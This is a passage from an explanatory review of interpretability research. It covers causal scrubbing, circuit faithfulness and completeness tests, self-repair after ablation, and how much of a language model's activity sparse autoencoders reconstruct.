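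The baseline for these percentages is the loss when the researchers shuffle which output goes with which string. This loss is very high, at 4.30, because the model is almost always certain, so a shuffled output is often confidently wrong. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, so a program that ignores the string and always gives a 26% probability of balanced has a loss of 0.573, which would recover 87% on the same scale. The combined hypothesis has a loss of 1.22, more than twice as high. The researchers acknowledged in a later comment that they should have included this comparison.

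They still consider the explanation meaningful, because scrubbing preserves the model's confidence, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. They expect that simply rescaling the scrubbed model's outputs would give a lower loss than the constant guess, but they didn't report trying it. One of their intermediate results gives some support, since it shows that an explanation can be fairly accurate despite a high loss. When they tested a hypothesis about how head 0.0 stores the proportion, the scrubbed model had a loss of 0.56, about the same as the constant guess, but was right on 87% of strings. Always answering "unbalanced" would be right on 74%.

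A high percentage can also have little to do with the claim being tested. When the team replaced head 0.0's contribution to heads 1.0 and 2.0 with its output on a random string, the model still recovered 84%, compared with 88% for the original hypothesis. Only about 4 of those 88 points therefore depended on the information from head 0.0.

### False hypotheses that pass

Causal scrubbing can also overrate a hypothesis. In the 77% test, the researchers assembled the input to head 2.1 from up to 40 different strings. The head outputs "unbalanced" if any position signals a failure, so one stray signal could produce the wrong answer. The researchers then made the hypothesis more specific by splitting each position's activation into four pieces and drawing each piece from a different string. The score rose to 84% because the stray signals partly averaged out, and the team regards this gain as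 illegitimate.

Chan and colleagues describe other ways a false hypothesis can score well. Suppose an induction head adds 10 to the score of the correct token, an inhibitory head subtracts 3, and other components add 3. A hypothesis that includes only the induction head still predicts the full effect of 10, because the contributions it omits cancel out. Chan and colleagues don't expect exact cancellation to be common.

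Swaps can even introduce information that the network lacks. In another of their examples, a model must guess an unpredictable bit. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model therefore guesses in easy rounds and answers "I don't know" in hard ones, which earns 0 points.

A false hypothesis might be that the model outputs its guess in easy rounds and the correct answer in hard ones. Scrubbing then replaces half of the hard inputs with easy ones on which the model happens to guess the required bit. The scrubbed model averages 5 points in hard rounds and about 2.6 overall, while the real model averages 0.25 overall.

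*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, an independent evaluation on small hand-built computations, found causal scrubbing reliable in some cases. One computation added four digits in a fixed order. The paper tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses, and the scrubbed loss rose as the hypothesized order became less accurate.

Other tests produced false positives. One computation summed a list of numbers, the last of which was always +1 or −1, and then wrongly added 2, so its average error was 2. The evaluators tested the false hypothesis that the last number is irrelevant. Scrubbing replaces +1 with −1 a quarter of the time, which reduces the error to 0, and −1 with +1 a quarter of the time, which raises it to 4. Otherwise the error stays at 2. The average is therefore still 2, and the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

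This kind of cancellation can happen only when a model makes errors, because otherwise a swap can't improve its answers. Language models meet this condition because they always have some loss on ordinary text.

The evaluators also point out that a hypothesis can be correct but vague. If a network computes whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ for positive numbers, the hypothesis that it computes whether $x_0 > x_1$ passes perfectly, although the network never compares the numbers directly. One of the method's developers replied that a more detailed hypothesis would avoid this problem. If researchers break a sorting algorithm into its steps, they can use scrubbing to test whether a network uses that algorithm or a different one.

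The same developer proposed choosing the swaps adversarially. A hypothesis implies that every permitted set of swaps is harmless, so testers could look for the set that makes the hypothesis look worst. The evaluators agreed that this would probably catch their main examples, but suspected that a worst-case score would be a less informative measure of how wrong a hypothesis is. Redwood's researchers also told the evaluators that they had started examining the loss on individual samples, where the cancellation in the addition example is obvious.

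Another commenter suggested comparing the full outputs of the original and scrubbed models, for instance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The developer objected that this would penalize an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise, which may have nothing to do with why the model performs well. Researchers can leave that noise out of the unexplained remainder if they want to predict average performance, but they may not be able to if they are looking for rare failures.

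Chan and colleagues had already proposed letting an opponent add details to a hypothesis and checking whether its score changes. They could not make this work in general, because the opponent may rewrite the network's computation in a form incompatible with the original hypothesis. They also suspect that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation.

### Twenty-six heads for one kind of sentence

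Most research on circuits uses tests that take less work than causal scrubbing. The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which found a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the name that occurs only once, in this case "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification.

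The circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name into the prediction. Two negative name movers instead lower the correct name's score. "Interpretability in the Wild" speculates that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

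"Interpretability in the Wild" measured performance by the logit difference, the pre-softmax score of the correct name, "Mary", minus that of the repeated name, "John". The full model averaged 3.56. To test the circuit, the paper replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This preserves information about grammar but removes information about which name occurred twice. The circuit's average logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, a faithfulness of 87%.

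The missing 13% is only part of what the explanation leaves out. The researchers ablated only attention heads, so all 12 MLPs ran in full during the test. The model can't do the task without the 11 MLPs after the first, and the circuit does not explain what they contribute. The researchers also could not explain how the S-inhibition heads come to attend where they do.

High faithfulness doesn't guarantee that a circuit contains everything the model uses. If a model has two separate mechanisms, either of which is sufficient, then a circuit with only one of them will be perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still perform alike:

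$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Here $F$ is the average logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model, and $K$ is the set of heads removed. The result should be small for every possible $K$. It was small when the researchers removed heads at random or one functional group at a time. But when they searched step by step for the set that made it largest, they found values of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not interpret them.

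"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the larger circuit's, but it matched the model much less well than the larger circuit did when heads were removed at random or by group. Measuring only faithfulness would have favored the less complete circuit.

The circuit did help the researchers predict a failure. Because the model relies on noticing repeated names, they inserted a sentence that also repeated the correct answer, "Mary". The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. The researchers admit that someone could have found such examples without the circuit. On the altered sentences, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a behavior the original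 analysis does not cover.

### One circuit, many scores

The 87% also depends on how the researchers ran the test. Miller and colleagues identified six choices in such experiments, including whether to ablate whole heads or the connections between them, what to replace the ablated activity with, and whether to treat token positions separately. They compared seven earlier studies of circuits and related mechanisms, and no two made the same choices.

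Miller's team retested the indirect-object circuit under different ablation choices. When they ablated connections outside the circuit at specific token positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit gave "Mary" a larger lead over "John" than the full model did. This is awkward because this version of the test most closely matches the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who described their circuit in terms of connections. Replacing activity with values from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing it with averages, and ablating at every token position lowered the scores further. Some variants gave scores below 0%.

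A circuit's score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. If we instead calculate a percentage for each prompt, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang's team used the first method. The second gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit.

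The circuit's scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit thus reproduces the model's average behavior much better than its behavior on individual prompts.

Some of the disagreement comes from researchers asking different questions. Replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their average over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the test covers only which name the model chooses. Replacing them with zeros also removes that information, so a circuit that passes must include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Both scores are valid, but a percentage means little without the task and the ablation used to measure it.

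### Self-repair

Ablation can also mislead, because the rest of the network may compensate for the missing part. When Wang and colleagues ablated all of the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they named backup name movers, had taken over. They guessed that these backups developed because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

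Researchers have since seen similar compensation elsewhere, and call it self-repair or, in one well-known case, the Hydra effect. Self-repair makes a component look less important than it is, because ablation measures the component's contribution minus the compensation. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), the most systematic earlier study, by Rushing and Nanda, concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single explanation.

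Ahmad's team argues that much of the compensation after ablation comes from components that were already counteracting the ablated component in the intact model, rather than from components that switch on after the damage. In their account, when the ablated component's signal weakens, so does the opposition to it.

To test this, they gave four openly available models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail. In each model they found one or two neurons responsible for more than half of the model's ability to tell them apart. Instead of deleting these neurons, they adjusted their signal by degrees. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 leaves a neuron at its normal value, 0 puts it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the correct verdict,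 and fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −2, for example, the component contributes −1 in the intact model, so it works against the correct verdict. It contributes 1 at a dose of 0 and 3 at a dose of −1. A researcher who compared only the intact and ablated models would think the component was acting as a backup. But a true backup would stay at its normal level until the signal fell below some threshold.

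Of the 81 later components that the neurons could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines also predicted the components' contributions at doses not used to fit them, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the law, and all seven counteracted the signal.

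The evidence for a gradual response is fairly strong within this range, but Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rule out other smooth curves. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off. They selected components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion with negative slopes may not apply to other components. Thirteen of the 81 components and three of the ten GPT-2 heads did not meet their criteria, so other kinds of compensation remain possible.

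The dose scale also helps explain why different ablations give different scores. Suppose a neuron has a value of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Each step of 1 in the dose changes the neuron's value by 1, so setting it to zero is a dose of −3, far beyond the full reversal at −1. If the values are 1 and −1, zero is the midpoint, a dose of 0. Zero ablation is therefore a very different intervention in each case, and the rest of the network responds differently.

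### Can software find circuits on its own?

Finding the indirect-object circuit took a lot of manual work, so several groups have tried to automate the search. ACDC, a method by Conmy and colleagues, goes backward through the network and ablates one connection at a time to see which matter. Subnetwork probing uses training to find a small set of components that reproduces the model's output. Head importance scoring estimates the effect of each ablation from gradients, which is faster than running every ablation.

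To evaluate these methods, researchers need a network whose true circuit they know. Miller and colleagues used two tiny transformers whose weights were compiled from written programs instead of learned through training. One of them calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x".

Conmy's team had tested the three methods on these networks, and none fully recovered the circuits the team considered correct. Miller's team traced the failure to a mismatch in how activity was replaced. In the "x" network, one connection carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activity with values from another input therefore changes nothing, while replacing it with zeros destroys information the network needs. Conmy's team had included this connection in the correct circuit, as zero ablation requires, but the search methods used or approximated swaps between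 inputs.

When Miller's team defined the correct circuit by swaps and adapted all three methods to work on connections, each method recovered it perfectly. This is encouraging, but trained networks are much larger, and nobody has written out their programs in advance. Their reference circuits are usually found by hand and have omissions of their own. An automated method could therefore score lower for correctly including a component that is missing from the published 26 heads.

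Language-model agents that do interpretability research are a further difficulty for evaluation, since they may have read about the famous circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit and lists heads it identifies as the published ones. The answer wrongly credits Anthropic with the discovery. It also describes the S-inhibition heads as directly lowering the score of the repeated name, but Wang and colleagues found that they work by redirecting the name movers' attention. An evaluation that checks only the list of heads could reward such an answer even if the agent had never examined the network.

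## How much of a model's activity do sparse dictionaries reconstruct?

A circuit accounts for one task, but an SAE covers all the activity at one place in a network, on any text, so researchers can measure what share of that activity it reproduces. Most results for language models are between 65% and 90% of the variance, excluding scores inflated by massive activations.

### How an SAE learns

An SAE's encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant to each resulting number, and applies a rule that sets most of the numbers to zero. The remaining nonzero numbers are the strengths of the active latents. The decoder multiplies each strength by that latent's direction and adds up the products. SAEs differ mainly in the rule that produces the zeros and in the penalty training applies to each active latent.

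The original rule, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. Templeton and colleagues combined it with this training objective:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with the strength $z_i$ of every latent, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The formula includes the length of each direction $d_i$ because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

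The L1 penalty makes every feature's estimated strength too small. Suppose only one feature is present, with strength $a$, and its latent has exactly the right direction, with length 1. Training then minimizes $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, where $z \ge 0$ is the latent's activation and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at $z = a - \lambda/2$, or at 0 if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature of strength 3 is estimated as 2.5, one of strength 1 as 0.5, and one of strength 0.4 as 0.

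Gao and colleagues looked for this shrinkage in trained SAEs. They kept the dictionary and the set of active latents fixed, then searched for the activation strengths that gave the smallest error. In ReLU SAEs, these strengths tended to be higher than those the encoder produced.

Gao's team used a different rule, TopK, in their own SAEs. It keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, because researchers fix the number of active latents in advance. TopK SAEs showed no bias toward small strengths and had lower error than ReLU SAEs with the same number of active latents. However, TopK uses as many latents for a comma as for a technical term, which the team considers wasteful.

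JumpReLU avoids this by learning a separate threshold for each latent. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged and values below it become zero, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. The training penalty counts active latents regardless of their strength. This makes training harder, because a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the count the same and so doesn't show which way to adjust the threshold. Developers therefore use an approximate slope near the threshold. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also penalizes any departure from a target L0.

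Removing the penalty on activation strength contributes to the instability that Delisle and Tan found among the most important latents. When they added a small penalty on activation strength to their TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents with a counterpart in a second SAE rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside the main direction of variance each changed by less than 1%. Two SAEs can therefore leave the same amount of a model's activity unreconstructed and still offer quite different explanations.

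### Why a short description leaves something out

Suppose an activation is the sum of 100 equally strong features at right angles to one another, and each latent stands for one feature. An SAE with 64 active latents then fails to reconstruct at least 36% of the activation's squared length, however well it is trained.

An SAE can get around this limit if some of its latents stand for combinations of features. But the number of combinations grows very quickly. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs and far more groups of three. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation with a single active latent by having an entry for each possible activation, but such a dictionary would explain nothing.

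Allowing more active latents also reduces the error, but the explanation stays useful only up to a point. When Gao's team set $k$ to 512 for GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream, the SAE learned many latents that fire on a large share of tokens, and these were noticeably harder to interpret.

The encoder adds some error because its single matrix multiplication does not find the best description the dictionary allows. When Gao and colleagues searched for the best feature strengths instead, the error fell noticeably, even in TopK SAEs.

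### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In one of the two best-known attempts to apply SAEs to large commercial models, both from 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. The paper reports that all three had fewer than 300 active latents per token and explained at least 65% of the variance. Because it gives the same bounds for each, it does not show how much the larger dictionaries improved the reconstruction.

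The share of dead latents, which never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, rose from 2% in the smallest SAE to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. So although the largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one, it had only about four times as many working latents, roughly 12 million. Some dead latents may represent real but rare features, since a latent that fires once in a hundred million tokens would probably be counted as dead.

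Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, using activations from five sixths of the way through GPT-4. Only 7% of its latents were dead. That left about 15 million working ones, more than in Anthropic's SAE, which had about twice as many latents in total. In tests without special measures, up to 90% of latents had died. The team reduced this by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by training dead latents to reconstruct what the working ones missed.

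This SAE scored 98.2% against zero ablation but left GPT-4 predicting text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Even the 10% may be too high. The team used passages of only 64 tokens and found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, probably because the residual stream holds more features by then.

An SAE can also reconstruct activations from latents that no one understands. Gao's team described each latent of a GPT-2 SAE by short patterns of tokens, such as a particular phrase with a gap in it. They used the patterns to predict how strongly each latent would fire, then ran GPT-2 with activations rebuilt from those predictions. In the best case, the model did better than one that sees only the previous token, but it lost most of the performance that the SAE had preserved. The patterns are very simple, so richer descriptions might do better. Still, the result suggests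 that people can explain less of a model's activity than an SAE can reconstruct.

### An error that more latents do not remove

Gao and colleagues also trained many smaller SAEs on GPT-4 to see how the error changes with the size of the dictionary, $n$, and the number of active latents, $k$. The formula that fitted their results has two parts:

$$\text{FVU}(n,k) \approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017\,+\,0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

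The first part is a power law that shrinks toward zero as the dictionary grows. The second does not depend on the size of the dictionary at all. The formula gives these values for two sizes:

| Active latents | Part that shrinks, 131,000 latents | Part that shrinks, 16.8 million latents | Constant part | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 22% | 10% | 20% | 42%, falling to 30% |
| 128 | 16% | 5% | 18% | 34%, falling to 23% |
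| 512 | 11% | 3% | 16% | 27%, falling to 19% |

The values for 16.8 million latents are extrapolations, because the team could not afford to train its largest SAE until the error stopped falling.

Even the part of the reconstruction error that shrinks with dictionary size shrinks slowly. With 128 active latents, halving it takes a dictionary about 23 times as large. Gao's team found that the number of training tokens needed also grows, roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. If computation is proportional to latents times tokens, halving this part of the error takes about 180 times as much computation.

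The researchers had not expected the constant, since a large enough dictionary can reconstruct anything, but their formulas fitted substantially worse without it. They say they do not fully understand it. They guess that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, some of which may be close to random noise.

When SAEs were trained on random noise vectors with 768 numbers each, the error fell as $n^{-0.04}$, where $n$ is the dictionary size, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for GPT-2 activations of the same dimension. At these rates, a dictionary a thousand times larger would remove 83% of the error on GPT-2 but only 24% of the error on noise. An error that shrinks as slowly as it does on noise is hard to distinguish from a constant over the range that researchers can test.

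The size of the constant is uncertain. Gao's team fitted a second formula to the lowest error an SAE can reach with a given amount of computation, and its constant was only 9%. The two formulas describe different training conditions, and the first is valid only when $k$ is much smaller than the number of dimensions. The constant also falls as $k$ rises, so it measures only the error that remains at a given $k$.

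Gao and colleagues found that, with 32 active latents, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that adding latents reduced the error less than it did for smaller models.

### Do SAE errors do more damage than random ones?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether an SAE's errors are harmless noise by replacing activations in GPT-2 small with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point equally far from the original. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more, and Gurnee called the SAE's errors pathological. The finding seemed to show that SAEs systematically miss something the model's predictions depend on.

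Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, questioned Gurnee's random point because its direction was chosen uniformly, while activations vary far more in some directions than in others. If nearly all of the variation lies in 50 of the 768 dimensions, a uniformly random step has only about 6.5% of its squared length in those dimensions and the rest in directions that the model may hardly use. An SAE's error probably lies mostly where activations vary, so it would do more damage than the uniformly random step even if it were random in every other respect.

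Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had already tried a more realistic baseline. They generated random activations with the same average and pattern of variation as real ones, and moved the original activation toward one of them. Lee and Heimersheim found that this baseline made random steps look too harmful. Moving toward another point also means moving away from the original, which partly erases what the model had computed about the current token and so does more damage than an unrelated change.

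Their new baseline takes the difference between two other random activations and adds it to the original. They also tried the difference between two real activations from other text. They then repeated Gurnee's experiment on about two million tokens, measuring damage by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The SAE's reconstruction still did far more damage than a uniformly random step of the same length, but generally about as much as steps in the new directions. In layer 6 the two were nearly equal for SAEs at several levels of sparsity. In other layers they differed more, and the researchers could not explain why.

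This is good evidence that Gurnee's gap came largely from the choice of baseline, at least in GPT-2 small. The SAE errors still raise the loss by the same amount, whichever baseline we use. And if activations are sums of features, the difference between two real activations, which the new baseline uses, is itself a sum of features, with some added and others removed. An SAE error that raises the loss as much as such a difference could well contain features that the model uses.

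Lee and Heimersheim also rescaled the errors to different lengths. For ordinary SAEs, errors from sparser SAEs did more damage than errors of the same length from less sparse ones. So the damage does not depend only on the length of the error vector, which is what FVU measures. These comparisons average over all tokens, and the pattern was less clear in individual cases.

### What the open collections reconstruct

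Since 2025, developers have mostly extended SAEs to more models and more layers, using smaller dictionaries than the two 2024 runs. *Gemma Scope 2* covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with up to about a million latents and a target of 10 to 150 active per token on average. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 32,000 to 128,000 latents and 50 or 100 active per token.

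The small SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, with 64 active latents, left roughly 12% to 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained, depending on the model. They still did better than a reconstruction from the 64 directions of greatest variance. Scores for *Gemma Scope 2* are not directly comparable because they cover all the variance, and the unexplained share is about 2.1 times as large outside the main direction. A *Gemma Scope 2* SAE that leaves 15% of the total variance unexplained may therefore leave about 32% unexplained outside that direction.

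The new collections report the effect on predictions as a rise in loss, without converting it to a percentage recovered. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU SAEs on three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. In the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, they compared SAEs with L0 targets of 80 and 160. The share of variance explained barely changed, but the higher target generally gave a smaller rise in loss. The additional latents seem to capture small activity that is useful for prediction.

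He and colleagues also found large differences between layers. SAEs on the residual stream and on MLP outputs preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did much worse in the next few, and did gradually better in later layers. They suggest that the first layers encode simple features that are easy to reconstruct and that the next few mix features more heavily, but they did not test this. A score from one layer may therefore be a poor guide to the rest of the model.

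The teams disagree about which parts of a layer are hardest to replace. McDougall and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs raised the loss more than MLP or attention SAEs, while He's team found attention SAEs the most damaging. This may be partly because McDougall's team reconstructed the output of the attention heads before the layer's final matrix multiplication, and He's team did so after it.

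Both teams tested their SAEs mainly on the kind of text they had trained them on. He and colleagues used educational web text, although the models are meant for conversation. Their scores may not hold for chats, code or unusual prompts. McDougall's team adapted its SAEs for instruction-tuned models by training them further on the models' own answers to users.

A good reconstruction score is also weak evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared SAEs trained on Pythia models with SAEs trained on the same networks with random weights. In many settings, the two had similar reconstruction scores and similar automated ratings of how interpretable their latents were. Part of any score may therefore reflect the structure of the text and the network's design rather than what the model learned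 in training.

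## What is the unreconstructed activity made of?

An SAE's error vector has as many numbers as the activation, so researchers can study it like any other activity in the network. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) did this for 329 published SAEs in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They use "dark matter" for all the variance an SAE leaves unexplained, while some other researchers use it only for features too rare to have been found. They began the work because the constant in Gao and colleagues' scaling formula suggested that larger dictionaries would never remove all of the error.

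### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues used SAEs from the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections and ran 300 texts of 1,024 tokens through the models. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each text, because early tokens are easier to reconstruct, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear formulas on 150,000 of these to predict the SAE's error from the original activation $x$, and tested them on the rest.

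One formula predicts only the size of the error, by multiplying each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adding up the results. In the reported results, it explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length across all the models, layers and SAE sizes tested. The layer-by-layer results are less uniform, with much weaker predictions in the first and last few layers. In most layers, the activation predicted the error's size better than the token's identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length or the model's loss did.

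A linear formula can predict the squared length of an error if the error is a sum of nearly perpendicular features with fairly steady strengths. For example, if an error is made of two features at right angles, one of which always has strength 2 when present and the other always strength 3, then multiplying the first strength by 2 and the second by 3 and adding the results gives the squared length exactly. The formula gives 2 × 2 = 4 when only the weaker feature is present and 4 + 9 = 13 when both are.

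Multiplying the activation by a matrix $B$ gives a prediction of the whole error vector. This prediction explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. If the features that an SAE missed lay at right angles to the ones it learned, the error would be the activation's component in the missed directions, and a matrix could compute it exactly. The prediction was worse for SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active latents, as we would expect if those SAEs had learned some of the missing features.

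The matrix's predictions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation, which suggests that the matrix does more than correct for shrinkage. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. If the matrix only corrected for this, its predictions would point in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1.

### Linear and nonlinear error

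The matrix splits the error into two parts:

$$e(x) = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{e(x) - Bx}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

The nonlinear error is what remains when we add the matrix's prediction to the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$. As a share of the activation's variance, it is

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx)$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in $x$ that the sum accounts for. (Both formulas omit a constant vector.)

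Linear error is not necessarily simple, despite its name, and predicting it does not explain it. An SAE that gives the same output for every input has only linear error, because $B$ can copy the activation. Yet this SAE misses everything, including whatever the network represents in complicated ways.

Nonlinear error can come from features that the network represents linearly. For example, an SAE might ignore a feature with its own direction whenever the feature's strength is below 0.5. The error would then be 0 at strength 0, 0.4 at strength 0.4, and 0 again at strength 0.8. No linear formula fits all three values, but the nonlinearity is in the SAE, not the network.

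With the number of active latents held fixed, the linear error in a middle layer of each Gemma model shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. With invented numbers, for example, a small SAE might leave 30% of the variance unexplained and a larger one 22%. If the matrix predicts 50% of the small SAE's error and 32% of the larger one's, the nonlinear error is about 15% of the variance in both cases.

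In four other layers, the nonlinear error did fall somewhat as dictionaries grew, although Engels and colleagues had too few SAEs there to be confident. It also fell when SAEs used more active latents.

Extending both trends to larger dictionaries with about 60 active latents, for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, gives a total error that levels off above the nonlinear error. If the trends continue, even an enormous dictionary would leave some linear error as well as the nonlinear error. The paper marks the region beyond the existing SAEs as an assumption, and nobody has trained the dictionaries that would test it.

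Larger SAEs also tend to reconstruct the same tokens poorly as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues multiplied a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single fixed number and found that this predicted a larger SAE's error well, though less well as the gap in size grew. On a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank with dictionary size, while the nonlinear error on each token mostly stayed the same. The constant average nonlinear error therefore does not seem to result from gains on some tokens offsetting losses on others.

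### Do the two parts differ in kind?

If linear error consists mostly of features the SAE has not yet learned, and nonlinear error does not, the two kinds of error should behave differently in other tests. Engels and colleagues ran several such tests.

They repeated the prediction of squared length on each part separately. The size of the nonlinear error was notably harder to predict than the size of the linear error, while the size of the whole activation was almost perfectly predictable. This fits the idea that nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary features. But features whose strength varies a lot would also make the size harder to predict, so the test isn't conclusive.

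They also split the error from one SAE with 16,000 latents into its linear and nonlinear parts, which were about equally large, and trained a new SAE on each. After about 100 million tokens, the SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part. A language model then described latents from both new SAEs based on examples and used its descriptions to predict when each latent would fire. It did about 5 percentage points better on latents from the SAE trained on the linear part.

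These gaps are all in the same direction, but they are small. The new SAE left more than half of the linear error unexplained, although an SAE should do well on error made up mainly of missing features. Either the linear error contains much besides missing features, or there are so many missing features that a new SAE captures only some of them.

Both the linear and the nonlinear error matter to the model's predictions, so later layers do not ignore the nonlinear part. When Engels and colleagues added either error back to the SAE's reconstruction, the loss improved roughly in proportion to that error's size, though the linear error may have helped slightly more for its size.

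Attempts to reduce the nonlinear error had limited success. One replaced the SAE's encoder with gradient pursuit, which builds a reconstruction by repeatedly adding the latent that best matches the remaining error and readjusting the strengths. With the same dictionary and the same number of active latents, this cut the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Poor encoding therefore seems to explain little of the nonlinear error.

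The other approach tried to predict the error from SAE reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs that feed into the activation. Each predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, and at most about 10% of the total error. The activation's own SAE reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this is partly expected because the nonlinear error is by definition partly a function of that reconstruction.

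The cap on active latents is a mundane explanation that fits several of these findings. An SAE limited to 60 active latents has to drop a weak feature when 60 stronger ones are present, but can keep it when fewer are. The same feature at the same strength then ends up in the error on some tokens and not on others. A linear formula can't capture this, a better encoder doesn't prevent it, and a larger dictionary may not help much. Allowing more active latents would help, and the nonlinear error did fall as L0 rose. Engels and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

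### A formula for what the error contains

In an appendix, Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum of features, plus a dense component $D(x)$ that no small set of directions can represent. An SAE learns only the $m$ most common features, and learns them imperfectly. Its error then has three sources:

$$e(x) = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i\, y_i}_{\text{unlearned features}} + \underbrace{D(x)}_{\text{dense component}} + \underbrace{I(x)}_{\text{introduced by the SAE}}$$

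Here $y_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its strength. The last term, $I(x)$, is the difference between the learned features and the SAE's imperfect version of them. They suggest that the linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and the dense component, and that the nonlinear error consists mostly of what the SAE introduces rather than activity it missed.

To check this, they needed activations whose true features they knew, so they used an SAE's reconstructions as the activations, since these are sums of known latents. They hid some of the latents, added random noise to the activations to stand in for the dense component, and added other noise to the SAE's output to stand in for the error it introduces. Their method recovered both amounts well, with correlations of 0.98 for the dense noise and 0.90 for the introduced noise.

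The same test failed on sums of random directions. Engels and colleagues drew 100,000 random vectors, summed about 100 at a time, and hid some of them without adding any noise. The estimated share of introduced error should have stayed flat as they hid more vectors, but it rose and then fell. They point to other evidence that random vectors are a poor model of real activations. Still, the method works only if a network's unlearned features are arranged much like the ones SAEs have already learned, and nobody can check that directly.

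Superposition is one reason it could go wrong. In the toy network that stores only the difference between two rare features, a linear formula recovers just half of each feature's variance. If an SAE learned one of the two perfectly and missed the other, half of the missing feature's variance would count as nonlinear error, even though it is an ordinary feature.

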